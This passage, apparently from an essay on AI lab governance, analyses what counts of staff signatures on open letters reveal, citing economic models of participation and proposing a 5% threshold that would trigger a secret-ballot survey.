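A leader who dislikes a letter can dismiss it by arguing that staff copied one another, so the number of signatures means nothing. Ekmekci and Lauermann pointed out that politicians often do something similar by attacking protesters' motives. Donald Trump said that people protesting against a Supreme Court nominee had been paid, Viktor Orbán often claims that George Soros is funding left-wing protests, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park looters.

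A leader who attributes signatures to copying may be right, since copying does happen, but the claim implies numbers that others can check. Suppose an executive thinks that only 5% of Anthropic's staff believe the text of *Pacing the Frontier* and that half of them signed. Then nearly 8% of the remaining staff must have signed something they didn't believe, at a company where nine in ten people felt free not to sign. The executive would need evidence of pressure inside particular teams to make that plausible.

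It also matters why signers copy one another. People in an information cascade believe what they sign, so their copying is a reason to doubt that they are right, but not that they believe it. Even then, a cascade can still reveal something true. Lohmann calls the Leipzig demonstrations a cascade and thinks they revealed how bad the regime was. Leaders should also apply the same discount to letters they like. Anyone who says the pressure at OpenAI made its staff's support for Altman meaningless should be as suspicious of pressure against signing a critical letter, which makes a count too low.

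Signatures can also become uninformative if leaders ignore them. In Battaglini's model, and in Ekmekci and Lauermann's, there is always an outcome in which the leader pays no attention and participation reveals nothing. At a lab, staff with real evidence and something to lose would be the first to stop signing, and the next letter would come mostly from people who sign everything.

### Organisers who chase the number

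If boards act on counts, organisers will try to raise them. For example, if a board promised to meet any demand signed by a third of staff, organisers would soon design letters to reach that share. They can raise a count harmlessly by reaching more people who agree, which raises a. But it is often easier to raise b by making the text so mild that hardly anyone could object, listing famous signatories first, or repeatedly asking reluctant colleagues to sign.

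Battaglini and colleagues still give a reason for making some promise. If a leader could commit in advance to changing policy at a certain count, signatures would work like votes, and staff would no longer have to guess how reluctant the leader was. A board can keep much of that benefit by promising to investigate rather than to grant the demand. It might commit to an independent secret-ballot survey and a published reply whenever 5% of staff sign a letter. Organisers would then gain little by inflating their count, because the survey would show that they had. Similarly, under American labour law, signed cards from 30% of workers can get a union a secret-ballot election but not recognition.

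A 5% rule would have drawbacks too. Small, determined groups could trigger one survey after another, and staff would tire of answering them. The rule would have triggered a survey at Anthropic in July 2026, but not at OpenAI, where about 3% had signed by the first evening, or at Google. It would also have missed Right to Warn, which only 13 people signed, although several of them had more to lose than most of the thousand who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A board therefore also needs a way to hear from one or two people with evidence, even when few people sign a petition.
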